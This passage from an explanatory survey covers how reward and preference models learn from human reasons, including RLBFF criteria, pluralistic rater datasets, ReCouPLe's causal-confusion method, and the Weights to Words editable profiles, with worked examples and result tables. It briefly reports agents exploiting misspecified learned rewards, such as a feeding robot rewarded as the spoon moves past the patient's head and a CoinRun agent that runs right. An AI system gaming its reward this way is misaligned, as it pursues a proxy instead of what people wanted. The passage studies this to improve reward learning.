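| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, from comparisons | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
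| Yes or no, trained only on "helpfulness" | 85.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on all criteria, always asked about accuracy | 85.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on all criteria, asked about one chosen for each type of task | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

*Percentage of pairs judged correctly, from Wang and colleagues.*

When length and formatting favor the wrong answer, the Bradley-Terry model loses 25 points and the model trained on criteria loses 5. In the example of the accurate and long summaries, asking only about accuracy is equivalent to choosing the weights (2, 0) when judging. The second row shows that some of the improvement comes from judging each answer separately as good or bad, even without a specific criterion.

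It is harder to tell how much of the rest comes from the raters, because the main results don't include the original Llama model's answers to the same questions. The model in the second row also had to judge helpfulness, and raters may reasonably count detail and good layout as helpful.

Training on different comparisons can also make a reward model rely less on length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a Bradley-Terry model that was trained only on the multilingual comparisons and scored 82.4 overall on RM-Bench, close to the 83.6 in the last row. Making the wrong answer longer lowered its accuracy by 6 points, compared with 25 for a model trained on the English comparisons. But it scored 69.4 on JudgeBench, much worse than the criteria model.

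The last row depends on which criterion the researchers chose for each type of task. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, they oddly chose "ethical compliance". The model got 74.5 percent of these questions right with that criterion, compared with 69.4 percent when asked about accuracy of information. Ethics has little to do with solving a logic problem, so the criterion's ordinary meaning can't explain the higher score. The difference may be due to chance, or the model may score many criteria as if they all meant roughly "good".

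Wang and colleagues built another test, PrincipleBench, to check whether reward models follow the criterion they are given. While writing critiques, HelpSteer3's raters had also ticked boxes for faults such as repetition or missing information. The team used these to assemble 487 pairs in which all three raters agreed that one answer met a criterion and the other didn't. The model trained on criteria got 91.6 percent right and the Bradley-Terry model 89.5 percent, a difference of about ten pairs.

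The Bradley-Terry model is not given the criterion, so its high score suggests that the answer that is better overall is usually also better on any given criterion. PrincipleBench therefore tests general judgment more than the ability to follow a criterion. A harder version would use pairs in which one answer is clearer and the other more accurate, and check whether the model changes its choice when the criterion changes.

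The criteria also helped when the team used them to train a chatbot. The language model Qwen3-32B rose from 44.0 to 55.6 on a newer version of Arena Hard, compared with 47.5 when the Bradley-Terry model supplied the rewards. But in this experiment the reward model trained on criteria wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and started from a different language model, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the criteria.

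### What "clarity: yes" leaves out

The rater who wanted a comment on line 5 said where it should go and hinted at the reason, which is that a reader could easily miss a one-character change. The label "Includes inline comments: no" leaves out both the location and the reason, so a model trained on it may learn to put comments everywhere, including on lines that are already clear.

Labels also lose the connections between reasons. Suppose a rater writes, "The answer is long, but the user asked for detail, so the length is fine." An extraction might produce "conciseness: no" and "follows the request: yes". Both labels are faithful to the text, but they omit the rater's point that the request cancels the objection. Dropping the partly met criteria probably makes this worse, because people tend to hedge when a merit and a fault compete. In the chatbot's training, the reward model also scored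 each prompt's answers on a single criterion, so the reward for that prompt didn't weigh one reason against another.

The method does have one advantage over those in the earlier sections when a reason stops applying. The criterion is part of the question, so a user can change it without retraining. Someone who wants a parody can ask about humor instead of accuracy. The user has to notice that accuracy no longer matters, though, because the model won't work that out from the label. But withdrawing a mistaken critique still requires retraining.

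### Raters who follow their own values

NVIDIA gave its raters a shared standard and treated most departures from it as errors. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead told raters to rely only on their own opinion and to disregard what the company or other people might value. The dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters also explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons.

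These explanations read differently from HelpSteer3's critiques. One rater preferred an answer "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace." Another parent could reasonably want firmer advice. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same set of answers, so researchers can study how preferences vary. NVIDIA would have filtered out much of that variation.

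Raters could give such reasons only if the answers differed. In a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in whether people preferred, for example, traditional or secular advice. The 21 language models they tested gave English answers that fit the preferences of only 41 percent of participants. If a grieving person wants an answer that draws on their faith, but all four options are secular, a comparison can't record that wish. Zhang and colleagues therefore had one model write several answers at once, with instructions to represent diverse values.

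Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They could follow their own values, but the team checked the quality of their work. During training, about 9 percent of tasks were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Auditors graded samples of the explanations, and a group of raters could start the real task only when at least 85 percent of its explanations were of medium or high quality. The team removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. These checks target inattention, copying and the use of AI tools, whereas NVIDIA's agreement filter also removes sincere minority opinions.

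Raters had to write their explanations in English so that the auditors could read them, although 66 percent of the comparisons concern text in other languages. Some raters will have explained their reasons less precisely than they could have in Hindi or Portuguese.

Zhang and colleagues suggest building the explanations into DPO, as Just and colleagues did with machine-written ones, but their own training experiments use preferences that GPT-4o labeled. Anyone who tries it will have to decide whose reasons the model should learn. A developer can pool HelpSteer3's critiques because the raters all applied the same standard. But pooling these explanations would teach a model both that firm advice is better and that gentle advice is better, unless the model also learns who wanted which.

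## Using the stated reason to find what the preference depends on: ReCouPLe

RLBFF turns a rater's reason into a question for the reward model to answer. ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning) uses the reason to determine which part of the model's representation may explain the rater's choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for robots. Separation tests are cleaner with robots than with text because researchers can change an object's color in a simulator without changing anything else.

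In the paper's opening example, someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. A rater compares recordings of the arm's movements, called trajectories. In every comparison, the arm picks up a large red box in one trajectory and a small blue box in the other, and the rater always prefers the large red box. A reward model can predict all of these choices from color alone. If it later scores trajectories with a large blue box and a small red one, it may score the one with the small red box higher.

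### Causal confusion in reward learning

When a model learns to depend on a spurious feature like color, researchers call it causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens to a reward model. It also mentions a related failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent trained to collect it can learn to run to the right instead.

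*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. In one task, a simulated robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, and it picked the better trajectory in 97.6 percent of new pairs. But a robot trained to maximize the learned reward succeeded only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for one trained on the true reward.

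In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes behind the patient's head, so the reward keeps rising. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model was 93 percent accurate on new pairs, but the robot succeeded 1 percent of the time.

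A robot searches for whatever its reward model scores highest. This takes it away from the situations in the training data, which makes a wrong reward model more harmful. In a simple reaching task, Tien and colleagues drastically improved the robot's performance by removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input. A developer could use a rater's reason to identify those features.

### Pragmatic Feature Preferences

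*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also learns from the features raters don't mention. In its main task, raters choose between two mushrooms, each described by six features, including color, smell and weight. They say which mushroom they prefer, how the two compare on individual features, and which features mattered. The method assumes that any feature a rater doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new training pairs by swapping the irrelevant values between the two mushrooms and keeping the same preference. For example, someone who chose a mushroom for its color should still choose it if the two weights were swapped.

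If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the rater mentions only one, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap the other five, so one comparison becomes 32.

The same trick works for the earlier summaries example. If the rater mentions only accuracy, the method adds a pair in which the accurate summary is shorter. When both weights start at zero, the two pairs push the length weight in opposite directions by the same amount, so it stays at zero and only the accuracy weight grows. The model ends up with weights of (2, 0) instead of (1, 1), which is correct if accuracy was the rater's only reason.

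Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 people recruited online, 12 for each type of question. The researchers taught them to read a reward function, which assigned values to a mushroom's features, and to calculate a tastiness score from it. Each participant then answered 30 questions according to the functions provided, not their own tastes. The reward models learned fastest from the answers that included descriptions of the important features, especially when few features affected the score. This shows that people can pass on a reason they have been given, but the study did not test whether they can work out their own.

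Participants who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who gave only a verdict. Those who also described which features mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration, but a study with 12 people per group could easily miss a moderate increase.

The method needs a list of features and a way to swap them. Peng and colleagues point out that this is hard with text, since nobody can simply swap the toxicity of two answers. A robot's camera images don't come with a list of features either.

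### Splitting a trajectory in two

ReCouPLe doesn't need the list because it works on the model's internal representation. A network called the encoder turns a trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ). A pretrained language model, T5, turns the task description ("pick up the larger cube") into a vector θ and the reason ("the cube is larger") into a vector ψ. Training changes only the encoder. The trajectory's score is the dot product φ(τ)·θ.

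The reason's vector ψ defines a direction. ReCouPLe splits each trajectory's vector into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Multiplying each part by θ splits the score as well, into r∥ (the part that the reason explains) and r⊥ (the rest).

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, with θ = (1, 0) and ψ = (1, 1). The encoder places the large red box at (4, 0) and the small blue box at (2, 0). For the large red box, φ·ψ is 4 and ‖ψ‖² is 2, so the part along the reason is (4/2) × (1, 1) = (2, 2), and the part at right angles is (4, 0) − (2, 2) = (2, −2). Taking the dot product of each part with θ gives r∥ = 2 and r⊥ = 2, for a score of 4. The small blue box splits into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives r∥ = 1 and r⊥ = 1, for a score of 2.

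The large red box therefore leads by 2, and the model gives it a 0.88 chance of being preferred. Half of this lead comes from the part at right angles to the reason. If that half is due to color, swapping the colors changes it from 1 to −1. It then cancels the other half, and the model has no preference, as with the weights (1, 1).

Now suppose training moves the large red box to (4, 2). Its score is still 4, so training on comparisons alone wouldn't favor this move. The vector now splits into (3, 3) and (1, −1), which makes r∥ 3 and r⊥ 1. The whole lead of 2 comes from the part along the reason. The other part adds 1 to each box's score, so swapping the colors no longer changes the prediction.

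### The loss terms

ReCouPLe's losses reward this kind of move. Write Δ∥ for the preferred trajectory's lead in r∥ and Δ⊥ for its lead in r⊥. Both versions of the method include a reason loss, −log σ(Δ∥), which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied only to the part along the reason. They differ in how they treat the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{equality}} = \Delta_\perp^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{inequality}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\parallel - \Delta_\perp) - \log\sigma(\Delta_\parallel + \Delta_\perp).$$

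| | Large red box at (4, 0) | Large red box at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead along the reason, Δ∥ | 1 | 2 |
| Lead at right angles, Δ⊥ | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from the comparison alone | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Reason loss | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Equality loss | 1.00 | 0 |
| Inequality loss | 0.82 | 0.25 |

The equality version requires the two trajectories to score the same on everything except the stated reason. The inequality version mainly requires the reason to account for more of the lead than everything else does. If Δ∥ were 3 and Δ⊥ were 1, the equality loss would still be 1.00, but the inequality loss would be only 0.15.

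The inequality loss is also closely related to Peng and colleagues' swaps. Its first term is the loss for an imaginary pair in which the two trajectories have exchanged their r⊥, and its second term is the ordinary loss for the original pair. ReCouPLe can make this exchange without identifying the features that r⊥ contains.

A further term keeps the encoder from pushing everything into the reason's direction. It penalizes a trajectory when r∥ makes up more than a set fraction α of its score:

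$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{|r_\parallel|}{|r_\parallel| + |r_\perp| + \epsilon} - \alpha\right),$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The total loss is a weighted sum of the reason loss, the ratio term, and either the equality or the inequality loss.

### Swapping the colors

For the separation test, Hwang and colleagues built four tasks in the ManiSkill robot simulator, in which an arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. The researchers generated 1,000 comparisons per task, each with the reason "the cube is larger", and then tested the reward models with the colors swapped.

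The baselines for ReCouPLe were models trained only on comparisons and a model that also used the reasons through an added loss. This loss, adapted from Pragmatic Feature Preferences but without its swaps of irrelevant features, trains the model to score the preferred trajectory higher along the reason's direction as well as overall.

| Training method | Pick (two tasks) | Place (two tasks) | Pick (four tasks) | Push (four tasks) | Place (four tasks) | Pull (four tasks) |
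|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, each task separately | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Comparisons, tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Reasons as an added loss | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

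*Share of color-swapped pairs judged correctly, from Hwang and colleagues, averaged over three training runs.*

With the original colors, every method in the two-task setting scored at least 0.94. With the colors swapped, the model trained only on picking comparisons fell to 0.540, close to chance. Training on placing as well raised the score to 0.600, which is the fairer baseline because ReCouPLe also trained on both tasks. Adding the reasons as a loss gave 0.620, and the equality version of ReCouPLe scored 0.820.

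The inequality version did little better than the added loss, probably because the two trajectories in each pair differed in little besides the cube, which suits the stricter equality rule. However, the equality version was not the best on every task. On pulling, it scored 0.860, below the added loss (0.913) and plain comparisons on all four tasks (0.907). Its lead over plain comparisons on picking also shrank from 22 points with two tasks to 7 with four, because more varied comparisons provide some of the same benefit as a reason.

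The model can confuse color and size more easily when its input is camera images. In a two-task test with such images, the model trained on plain comparisons scored 0.167 on picking with the colors swapped, so it was choosing by color most of the time. The model trained with the added loss scored 0.290, and the one trained with the equality version scored 0.707.

A reward model can score well on pairs and still train a robot poorly, as happened in the feeding task, so Hwang and colleagues also trained robots on the learned rewards. Robots trained on ReCouPLe's rewards generally succeeded more often on the color-swapped tasks than robots trained on the alternatives.

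### When a reason needs a place in the model

The added-loss method and ReCouPLe used the same comparisons and reasons, and even the comparisons-only models had the words "larger cube" in their task descriptions. In the two-task test, accuracy improved because of a rule about how the model could use that information. When Hwang and colleagues removed the loss on the part at right angles but kept the split, average accuracy on color-swapped pairs fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.710 average for comparisons alone on the same two tasks.

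Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues explained why in an earlier workshop paper, *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*. The added loss trains the model to detect the stated feature but doesn't stop other features from influencing the score. A model can learn that the preferred cube is larger and still score cubes higher for being red.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), a different group, found something similar in *Masked IRL*, where people teach a robot by demonstration. Their reward model takes an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" as an extra input. A language model also marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, and training penalizes the reward model if its score changes when the irrelevant numbers do. A reward model that used the instruction only as an input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable performance.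 The method also did better in tests with a real robot arm, on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding the arm by hand.

An added loss can still be enough. With images and four tasks, it raised accuracy on color-swapped picking from 0.533 to 0.807. In the workshop paper, it raised accuracy on an unseen pushing task from 0.328 to 0.695, but the comparisons-only baseline was weak, scoring just 0.327 on one of its own training tasks.

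In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) got a much stronger effect just by training agents to predict explanations. Their agents had to find the odd one out among several objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color. Agents trained to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time.

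These explanations were also synthetic, but their wording changed with the shape or texture of the object they described. To predict them, an agent had to learn to recognize those properties. In the ManiSkill tests, the reason was the same sentence every time, so predicting it would have taught the model nothing. This may explain much of the difference.

### What ties the reason to size

Nothing in ReCouPLe's losses connects the word "larger" to size. The encoder determines which features lie along the reason's direction. If the larger cube were red in every task, the encoder could represent redness along that direction and satisfy all the losses.

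The different tasks rule this out. The larger cube is red in picking and blue in placing, but the reason is the same, so size is the simplest feature that fits the direction in both. All of ReCouPLe's reported results come from training on at least two tasks together, and in the tests with swapped colors, the colors were always reversed between some of the training tasks. The original toy box example has only one task and one color scheme, so it is harder than any of the experiments.

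A useful control would repeat the color test with a false reason, such as "the cube is smoother". If accuracy stayed near 0.820, the improvement would come from forcing several tasks to share a direction, whatever the sentence meant. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some grounds to suspect this. In its study, three people compared robots' behavior without knowing which reward model had trained each robot. Adding reasons to the comparison loss raised the share of favorable judgments from 33 to 65 percent at one setting and from 23 to 67 percent at another. But combining comparisons with a regularization term, which constrains the model during training, did about as well as the full objective (68 against 67 percent, and 82 against 80).

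### Paraphrases, missing reasons and a new task

Hwang and colleagues also replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, such as "cube is bigger", "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". The equality version's accuracy on color-swapped picking rose from 0.820 to 0.867, so this version doesn't depend on exact wording.

Giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs lowered accuracy to 0.783 but kept over 80 percent of the gain over plain comparisons on both tasks. With reasons on every pair, the equality version scored 0.733 after 200 comparisons per task, while plain comparisons reached 0.693 after 2,000. On these figures, a rater could spend several times as long on each comparison to state a reason and still save time overall. In this test, however, the reason was a single sentence that someone could have written once for the whole dataset.

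The researchers used more varied reasons to test transfer to a new task in Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks. They trained reward models on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested them on lifting the object with no wall. Plain comparisons scored 0.547, the added loss 0.553, the inequality version 0.627 and the equality version 0.663. Since each task had only 100 test pairs, any of these scores could easily be off by 0.05. ReCouPLe did worse than plain comparisons on one of its training tasks, pushing past a wall (0.843 for the equality version, compared with 0.893).

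That loss may come from treating one reason as complete. Meta-World trajectories differ in grip, speed and path, and several of these can matter at once. If a rater says only "it lifts the object cleanly", the equality version trains the model to ignore every other difference between the two trajectories, including ones the rater cared about. The inequality version is less strict, and it did better in another Meta-World test with varied reasons and misleading background colors, scoring 0.793 against 0.713 on pushing and 0.900 against 0.760 on pushing past a wall.

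### Reasons from a program

No person gave any of the reasons in these experiments. In the color test, a program attached the same true sentence to every pair. In Meta-World, it drew from a list of 15 sentences, each matching one component of the known reward. If Δⱼ is the preferred trajectory's advantage on component j, the program chose that component's sentence with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\Delta_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\Delta_k)}.$$

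Advantages of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program usually cites the most important component and sometimes a lesser one, which Hwang and colleagues compare to human behavior. Occasionally it cites a component that made no difference. People may also cite something outside the true reward or misunderstand their own preferences, neither of which the simulation includes. All the tasks were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that real rationales may be noisy or expensive to collect.

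ReCouPLe also uses reasons only during training, so withdrawing one means retraining the encoder.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can revise which features it treats as relevant. It keeps an explicit list of features, which a language model edits whenever a person types a correction. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add distance from the laptop, broaden this to all electronic devices, and drop a feature for avoiding a bowl. The robot then learns new weights from demonstrations. Twelve people typed corrections in their own words, and FLEX learned the intended reward when the researchers combined these with demonstrations on a real arm. As in the mushroom study, though, the researchers had assigned the preferences. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense to interpret corrections,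 which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

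## Letting people read and edit what a preference model has inferred: Weights to Words

ReCouPLe needs someone to supply the reasons, and FLEX needs a person to notice a mistake and describe it. In Weights to Words, which Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas introduced in July 2026, a model instead starts by inferring what matters to a person from their choices. It states each inference in a short sentence, such as "You love humor," which the person then confirms, changes or deletes. Recognizing a reason is probably easier than composing one, but a ready-made sentence is also easy to agree with.

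### From choices to named dimensions

Before anyone makes a choice, the researchers prepare a list of dimensions for the domain, such as films.

1. Reasons. They sample 100 pairs of options. For each pair, a language model lists five reasons why someone might choose the first option and five for the second. Each reason has to be a general taste that could apply to other films too.
2. Names. The model merges these reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into a short list of dimensions. Each dimension is a quality that an option can have more or less of, such as humor.
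3. Scores. The model compares options two at a time on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns its verdicts into a score for every option.
4. Vectors. A second model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers. Regression then finds the direction in this space along which the scores rise, and that direction becomes the dimension's vector.

The experiments used ten dimensions per domain, such as emotional depth, action and visual spectacle for films, and privacy, tradition and social harmony for moral dilemmas.

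All the reasons in the first step are a language model's guesses about what people might want. People can later adjust a reason's weight, but they can't add a reason. The researchers also drew up 15 dimensions for chatbot answers. The prompt asked for tastes that differ between people and ruled out general judgments of quality. The 15 dimensions don't include accuracy, so a rater who preferred a summary "because it is accurate" couldn't select that reason.

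### One profile before and after an edit

The model describes a person by a list of weights θ, one per dimension. If u is the chosen option's score minus the rejected option's score on each dimension, the probability of that choice is σ(θ·u).

After each choice, a panel shows three dimensions on which the two options differ strongly. For films, each dimension has one of five levels: prefer to skip, not into it, indifferent, like or love. The system preselects a level based on the choice, so someone who picks the much funnier film sees "love" next to humor. Some participants could only affirm or remove each inference, while others could choose any of the five levels.

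The system turns each level into a number, counts a removed inference as zero, and averages the responses for each dimension. It then rescales the result to the same length as the weights it had fitted to the choices alone. Call this vector θ̄. The final fit in outline minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \sigma(\theta\cdot u_t) \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;+\; \mu\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards weights that explain the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them toward what the person said. The strength μ determines how much the person's words count relative to their choices.

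Suppose a viewer sees only pairs in which one film is one unit higher in both humor and action, and she picks that film 88 percent of the time. As with the accurate and long summaries, these choices determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 2, and the fit gives each a weight of 1. The viewer then affirms humor and removes action every time, so θ̄ points along humor alone and has length √2 (about 1.41).

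| | Humor weight | Action weight | Chance of choosing the funnier film with more action | Chance of choosing a funnier film over one with more action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| After the edits | 1.71 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If μ is small and λ much smaller, the choices still fix the sum at about 2, and the edits set the difference at about 1.41. Predictions for the old kind of pair stay the same, while those for the new kind change. Action keeps some weight because the method treats the edits as evidence about her tastes rather than as final.

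Because the edits are separate from the choices, the system could also drop an edit that the person takes back. Refitting ten weights is quick enough to run in a web browser, whereas most of the earlier methods would have to retrain a network. But a fixed weight can't represent an exception, such as loving action films except when watching with children.

### Two experiments, on dilemmas and films

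The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 450 people for a study of moral dilemmas and 449 for a study of films. After five practice questions, each participant made 20 choices, picking either the action that was "more ethical or understandable" or the film they would rather watch right then. About a third of participants only made choices, a third could affirm or remove inferences, and a third could set levels. To measure accuracy, the researchers held out one choice at a time and predicted it from the rest.

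| Comparison | Dilemmas, accuracy | Films, accuracy | Dilemmas, preference for profile | Films, preference for profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Affirm or remove, against no feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Set a level, against no feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

*Accuracy in percentage points. Preference is the average on a signed six-point scale, where positive values favor the profile that used the feedback.*

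Named dimensions predicted choices much better than the same number of random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. A stronger baseline is the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method can find without using words. The named dimensions did better than these on dilemmas and about as well on films, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

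Feedback added less, and on films it helped only the people who could set levels. It helped most after a few choices and less as choices accumulated. The amount of feedback the model used also mattered. During the experiment, μ was 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films, and both values turned out to be too high. The accuracy figures in the table come from settings the researchers later tuned on other participants. With the original settings, feedback added 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and no more than 0.5 on films.

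Those original settings produced the profiles that participants rated. At the end of the session, each person saw two profiles, one based on their choices alone and one that also used their feedback, and said which was more accurate. Participants favored the profile that used their feedback in every condition. This preference was strongest for films, although there that profile predicted their choices hardly any better than the other. People may like a profile because it repeats what they have just told the system.

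Nobody separately measured how much time or effort an edit took. The median session lasted 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, but these figures include participants who gave no feedback. Those who gave feedback reviewed 60 inferences each. In a related approach, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview people about what they want. Users reported that this took less effort than writing a prompt or labeling examples, and that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

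### What an edit is

The model treats the removal of "You love action" the same way whether the viewer is reporting that action played no part in her choices, is resolving to watch less of it, or just finds the profile more plausible without it.

There is good evidence that people can give accurate reports of this kind. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to their choices was at least 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw the same choices, and were paid for accuracy, did worse at guessing the weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers seem to have known something that their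 choices didn't show. But individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted who would be accurate, which makes it hard to know whose edits to trust.

In Weights to Words, a gain on held-out choices suggests that the feedback contains information about a person's tastes, but some of that information may not come from the person's edits. Accepting every suggestion still changes the model, because the preselected levels summarize the person's choices. With only 20 choices and ten weights to fit, adding this summary could improve predictions even if the person edits nothing. A useful control would feed the untouched suggestions back into the model. The held-out test also has to exclude the feedback given with the held-out choice, since the preselected levels reveal which option the person picked.

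The film results are some evidence that the edits themselves mattered. The same kind of suggestions gave no gain when people could only affirm or remove them, but a gain of 2.6 points when people could set levels. On dilemmas, the simpler format did better. The researchers also simulated people whose feedback was truthful apart from a 10 percent chance of error on each dimension. With the original settings, this feedback added 3.7 and 5.7 points on dilemmas, at least twice as much as real feedback did. The simulated people had unusually clear tastes, so the gap doesn't show how many real edits were untrue, but it is consistent with many of them not being accurate reports.

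People can accept a plausible suggestion without checking it against anything they remember, and they will even defend choices they did not make. Accepting a suggestion can look just like a true report, because if the suggestion happens to be right, agreeing with it improves prediction whether or not the person checked it.

A sincere resolution to change can fail a test based on past behavior. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the person's feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If they ask for fewer, a test on held-out clicks from those two weeks would count the request as a mistake. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a small study of profiles that people adjusted with sliders, one participant gave "I'll be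 more inquisitive" as an example of what a slider let him express, which sounds more like a plan than a description of past behavior.

Comparing predictions of choices made before and after an edit could help show whether the edit is a report of an existing preference or a resolution to choose differently. A true report should improve predictions of both earlier and later choices, while a resolution should improve only the later ones. The published accuracy figures pool the two. Even a gain on later choices would be ambiguous, because someone who has just agreed that they love humor may pick a comedy next to be consistent.

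A commercial system has to decide how to interpret a user's edits. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes an editable list of interests that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook. The system requires support in a user's history for any interest it infers, but not for one the user adds. It doesn't treat an added interest as evidence about the past, and a user's edits override later inferences until the user changes them. Meta's system therefore treats an edit as an instruction, whereas Weights to Words treats it as evidence that enough contrary choices can outweigh. Meta's approach suits someone who has changed their mind, while the Weights to Words approach is safer if people often misdescribe their tastes.

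In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5 percent of the interests displayed by Meta's system accurate. This is encouraging, but the figure would also be high if users readily accepted plausible descriptions.

### When the words mean different things

An edit helps only if the person and the model mean the same thing by "emotional depth." In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested how much teaching depends on such agreement. In their game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects. An object's shape and color determined its value, which only the teacher could see. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent written messages or demonstrated by playing the round while the learner watched. Half of the teachers also saw the shapes and colors that the learner saw, and the rest saw only the values.

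| Teaching | Teacher sees shapes and colors | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

*Average final scores from Sumers and colleagues. Players without a teacher averaged 59, and players who could see the values themselves averaged 168.*

Without a shared view, written teaching was no better than no teaching, but demonstrations worked as well as they did with one. Teachers who saw the shapes and colors could state a general rule, such as that pink circles are valuable. The others wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round.

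Language has an advantage when both sides can see the relevant features. In *Show or tell?*, a follow-up with 492 pairs of players, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found that written messages taught complicated rules better than demonstrations did. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. Teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the game hard for all except the simplest rules.

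Like a demonstration, a choice without a stated reason is easy to give and leaves the model to work out the reason. It also remains valid evidence when the person and the model use different concepts. If the vector called "emotional depth" actually tracks how sad a film is, someone who loves subtle characters and sets the level to "love" will get more tragedies, but her choices between films would still reflect her taste.

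The experiments used practice questions to guard against this. In each one, participants saw one dimension with its definition, picked the option that had more of it, and learned whether the model's scores agreed. This taught them to use at least some of the words as the model did. Users of an ordinary app would not get this practice, so their edits might help less.

Chatbot answers may be a harder case. The 15 named dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation in a set of 50 answers, while ten dimensions captured 15 percent in each of the other two domains. The chatbot dimensions also overlapped more, and the researchers did not test them with people.

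The 2020 study suggested that teaching in general should start with demonstrations, followed by specific corrections in words. Weights to Words follows the same order. Keeping μ small limits the damage when the user and the system interpret a word differently.

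## An agent that stores reasons and ranks them: reason-based moral agents

Weights to Words stores a person's reason as a fixed weight, which can't represent an exception. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that stores each reason as a rule and ranks the rules for cases where they conflict. The agent learns from corrections that name a duty and the fact behind it, such as "You should have rescued her, because she was drowning." Dargasz built the agent and tested it in a simulated world for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

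### Why a total loses the reasons

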